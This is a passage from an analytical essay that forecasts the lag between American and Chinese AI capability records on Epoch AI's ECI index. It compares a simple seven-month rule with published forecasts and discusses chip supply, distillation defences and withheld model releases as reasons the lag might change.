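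The confidence intervals are a more basic problem. Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval runs from 151.3 to 155.1 and Qwen3.7-Max's from 151.9 to 155.6, so the data barely distinguish the two models. Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026, partly for this reason. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two models directly. Anyone who repeats the test should take all scores from the new version, and some of the matches may change.

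Using American models from 2025 does avoid a bias towards short lags. Chinese models have matched all of that year's American records, including those that took a long time to match. Among the 2026 records, only those matched quickly have a known lag so far. For example, Chinese models matched GPT-5.3 Codex after 5.3 months, but had not matched GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, by 1 September.

### A Chinese model at 160

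Sentinel, a forecasting team that publishes regular bulletins on global risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable, defined as an ECI score of 160 or higher, by March 2027. Individual forecasts ranged from 65% to 80%, and the 73% is their geometric mean. The forecast seems to date from the first half of July 2026, judging by the timestamp of a link in the replies, so the forecasters probably had not seen Kimi K3.

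The first American model above 160 was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out on 23 April 2026 and scores 161.7. The rule therefore gives a date of 23 November 2026 for a Chinese model at 160, with a range from 23 August 2026 to 23 June 2027.

To compare the simple rule with Sentinel's 73%, we need to convert it into a probability. By September 2026, Chinese models had matched 15 American records, starting with GPT-4's, after an average of 7.0 months. Only GPT-4's record took longer to match than the 10.3 months between 23 April 2026 and 1 March 2027. Applying the rule of succession to 14 successes in 15 gives 88%. But only eight different Chinese models made those matches, and counting each model once gives 80%. The simple rule therefore implies a chance of 80% to 90%, and even Sentinel's most optimistic forecaster was at the bottom of that range.

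If a Chinese model reaches 160 in time, Sentinel's Brier score will be 0.07, and a forecast of 85% from the rule would score 0.02. If none does, the scores will be 0.53 and 0.72. The rule's forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 79%.

On 1 September 2026, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's table had reached an ECI score of 160. Kimi K3 was closest at 157.3, and the top of its 90% interval was 159.7. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, from August, scored 156.4. The evidence for later models is indirect. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 18 points less than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. In two earlier versions of that index, 18 points corresponded to between 14 and 21 ECI points. Fable 5.2 has an ECI score of 174, which would put Kimi K3.1 Pro between 153 and 160. It is unlikely to be worse than Kimi K3, so the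 upper part of that range, just short of the threshold, is more plausible. This conversion is very rough because Artificial Analysis had changed its formula again by late November.

The rule's central date has therefore come without a clear success, but the rule has not failed, because its range runs until June. The result so far does make Sentinel's caution look reasonable. A member of Sentinel's team explained that caution in a reply to a reader, saying that Chinese models would reach the threshold if the trend continued, but that a shortage of chips could stop it.

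The threshold also no longer matches the model it was supposed to represent. Claude Fable 5 scored about 160 in July, according to scaling01, and 162.5 in September. A Chinese model could now meet the threshold while scoring 2.5 points below Fable, a gap of about two months of progress. Anthropic reached Fable's level on 9 June 2026, so the rule gives 9 January 2027 as the date a Chinese model will match it.

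### Forecasts about Mythos

In April 2026 Sentinel's forecasters had also estimated when an open-source model would have the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Their average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the rule gives 7 November 2026, with a range from August 2026 to June 2027. Sentinel's average date was five weeks later, and its range was more than twice as wide.

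A reader asked Sentinel whether the July forecast meant that its forecasters had changed their minds. Their views had probably not changed much. If the April forecast had a median of 15 December and the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, it implies a 65% to 70% chance by March 2027, close to the 73% in the July forecast.

The two questions measure different things, however. The April one covers open models from any country, and "Mythos-level" has no numerical definition. Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview. scaling01 converted its score from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Kimi K3, the best open model in September, was almost four points lower on that scale. A rule with a shorter lag, the four-month average for open models in early 2026, would have forecast a match in August and has already failed.

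Someone who thinks of Mythos mainly as a hacking model might judge differently. In a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Finding an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting one that a patch reveals, so the result alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos. It could still lead to a dispute about how to resolve the question.

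In June 2026, Elon Musk expected parity with Mythos in early 2027, while Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, expected it sooner. The rule's November date supports Tang's forecast. Early 2027 is nine to twelve months after the announcement of Mythos, longer than Chinese developers have taken to match any model since GPT-4 except o3. But scaling01's trend for all Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from late December to mid-June, and its separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in the last days of December. The evidence from late November also slightly favours Musk's forecast. Nobody can score either forecast properly, because neither includes a probability or a test for parity.

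### Is the lag already changing?

The lag, measured by how long Chinese developers took to match American records, shrank for a while. They took 7.6 to 9.4 months to match records set from April to August 2025, and 5.3 to 7.1 months to match those set from October 2025 to February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar decline. One technology executive told NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that "soon there won't be a gap at all", a prediction that repeats the mistake of people who extended the trend after R1.

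Other evidence from 2026 points to a constant or growing gap. In May, CAISI's chart of each country's best models showed China losing ground. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda. In December, Qian wrote that the index showed China "nowhere close to catching up".

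These reports don't yet justify replacing seven months with another number. The shorter lags come from only a few Chinese models, and most reports of a longer lag are about unreleased models.

### When the rule should fail

Tighter chip supply should lengthen the lag, but perhaps by less than people expect. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power to stay seven months behind, its computing power and efficiency together must grow about 52-fold a year, on the figures used earlier for the catch-up calculation. If such a developer suddenly lost a third of its chips, the lag would grow by

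12 × ln(1.5) / ln(52) ≈ 1.2 months

If China's computing power stopped growing altogether, the wait would be about ten months and would keep getting longer. Forecasters should watch for a long delay between Chinese records. If no Chinese model has reached 160 by early February 2027, the wait will be longer than any since GPT-4's, and they should add two or three months to their forecast. Large deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to China should shorten the forecast.

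Better defences against distillation also point to a longer lag, and DeepSeek's internal estimate was up to nine months. Anthropic described its strengthened defences in October, according to Tom's Hardware, so Chinese models that finish training in 2027 are the first real test. If they still match American models within seven months, the defences matter little. Seeing which developers fall behind would help to separate this cause from the chip shortage. If only those that rented chips abroad do, the shortage is the more likely cause, but if developers with plenty of their own chips do too, forecasters should suspect the loss of American models' answers.

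The measured lag shrinks when American companies withhold their models, because it is counted from the public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June and lifted them two weeks later. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, GPT-5.6 was at first available only to trusted partners, at the government's request. If the usual delay between internal use and public release grows from six weeks to three months, a Chinese match should come about six weeks sooner after the American release than the rule predicts, even if Chinese progress is no faster. The effect may be smaller in practice, because developers can't distil a model until they can use it. Forecasters should therefore record when a company first used a model internally,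 a date that system cards sometimes give.

The last possibility is that AI speeds up research most in the companies with the most chips. The first sign would be American records above the old trend, and there has already been one. Bogaart and colleagues reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is about six points above Epoch AI's trend line for that date, or five months of progress at the old rate. The comparison is rough because the method changed.

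When American developers improve faster, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in months grows only if Chinese developers don't speed up afterwards. To match the American score within seven months, Chinese developers would have to raise their best score from Kimi K3's 157 to 174 in the eleven months to June 2027, a rate of about 18 points a year. Their best score rose by about 13 points in the year before Kimi K3. If it is still rising at that rate in the spring of 2027, the lag for the American models of late 2026 will probably exceed seven months.
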